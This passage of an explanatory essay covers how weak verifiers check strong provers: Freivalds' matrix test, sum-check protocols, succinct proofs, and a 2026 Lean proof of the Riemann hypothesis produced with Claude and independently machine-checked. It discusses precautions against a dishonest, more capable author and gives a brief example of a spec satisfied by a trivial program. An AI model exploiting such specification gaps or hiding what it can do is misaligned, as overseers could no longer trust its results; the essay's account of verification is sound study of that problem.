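Matrix multiplication is the simplest case. Suppose a data centre claims that C is the product of A and B, two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each. Rūsiņš Freivalds observed in the 1970s that a verifier can pick a list r of 10,000 random numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or 300 million multiplications of numbers, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, A(Br) and Cr will almost certainly differ.

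In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended fast checking to a much larger class of computations. They treat the computation as a layered circuit and use the sum-check protocol to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before, until only a claim about the input is left. The verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers, and very slowly with the number of gates in each layer. The verifier therefore saves a lot of work when many processors could share the computation, but little when it is a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

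A prover can also condense its side of the conversation into a short written proof that anyone can check later. Some cryptocurrency networks use such proofs to confirm thousands of transactions at once. The proofs usually rely on a hash function, and a prover that could find two inputs with the same hash might prove something false. With a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The guarantee therefore assumes that the prover has limited computing power and that finding such a pair is as hard as conjectured. A verifier who can ask the prover questions needs neither assumption. Making the proof can also take thousands of times as much computing as the original task.

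### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 197 days to read at one line a second without a break.

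Checking it by computer took much less time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The full proof fills about 62 gigabytes, so checking it takes a large workstation or a rented server, which is far less computing power than an AI company has.

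The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported list of proof steps instead of the original code, so malicious code could not have interfered. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

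These precautions don't require anyone to follow the argument, and they would make sense even if the author were dishonest and far more capable than the people checking the proof. The communities expressed full confidence that the proof was correct and looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. A weak agent can therefore know that a theorem is true long before it understands why.

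### Where checking stops

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because the statement takes two lines of Lean and experts had examined it. It was already in Lean's mathematical library when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in the code was exactly this statement.

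Even short statements contain details that a reader could miss. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, but the zeta function has no natural value at 1, so the statement excludes that point. Mistakes are easier to make when describing software. For example, if someone asks only for a proof that a program always returns its list in order, a program that always returns an empty list qualifies, because they forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

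Many important questions have no formal statement. Nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a ten-year company strategy to be wise or for a new drug to be safe in people. A strong agent could prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the drug, but the weak agent would still have to judge whether the model matches how the drug acts in the body, and might need laboratory experiments to do so.

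The strong agent must also be able to produce the proof. A prover that runs the sum-check protocol on a formula with 200 variables by adding up the values would need 2²⁰⁰ steps, more than a year of the Sun's output could power at Landauer's limit. Interactive proofs of polynomial length cannot settle every sentence of WS1S, the logic that Stockmeyer and Meyer studied, because deciding those sentences takes far more than polynomial memory, and Shamir's theorem limits such proofs to questions that can be decided in polynomial memory. And by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

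A weak agent also depends on what the strong one chooses to show it. An AI company could prove that it had broken a cipher by decrypting messages that outsiders had encrypted with fresh keys, without revealing its method, but it has no comparable way to prove that it hasn't broken one.
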